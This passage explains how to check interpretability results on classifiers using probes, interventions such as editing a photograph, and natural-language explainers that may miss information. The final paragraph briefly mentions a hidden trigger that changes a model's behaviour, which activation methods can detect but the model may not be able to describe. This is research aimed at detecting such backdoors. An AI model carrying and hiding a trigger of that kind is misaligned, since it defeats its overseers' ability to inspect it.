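A probe can miss information stored in a form that a linear decoder cannot read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs might be able to read such information, so a failed probe does not prove that an explainer guessed. Dingeto found that probes fell nearly to chance after the target model was trained for 1,500 more steps, although the information was still there, so a new probe is needed whenever the classifier changes. A successful probe may also have learned something other than water.

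Editing the photograph is a useful way to check a failed probe. If removing the lake changes the classifier's score, something about the lake reached every complete layer, even if it was mixed so thoroughly with other evidence that no decoder could identify it as water.

An intervention can fail even when the classifier uses the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their edit of the "rabbit" rhyme worked only part of the time. They suggested that the plan for the rhyme may have mattered more at another layer, been spread over several tokens, or been reproduced imperfectly by the reconstructor. An intervention on the water can also fail because a second cue, such as the beak, is enough by itself for the same decision. A successful intervention can also mislead if it changes more than the intended information.

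For the last step, researchers should sample several explanations, from more than one layer and position, and compare the probability that the explainer names the water with the probabilities that it names other possible reasons. Giving the explainer a list of reasons can reveal one that its free-text explanations omit, but the list can also suggest a reason, so researchers should also use it with photographs in which the classifier did not rely on water. If an explainer trained on a different classifier can read the same activations, it may report information that the original explainer misses. Some information may still go unreported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which other methods can detect in the activations but which the model may be unable to describe.
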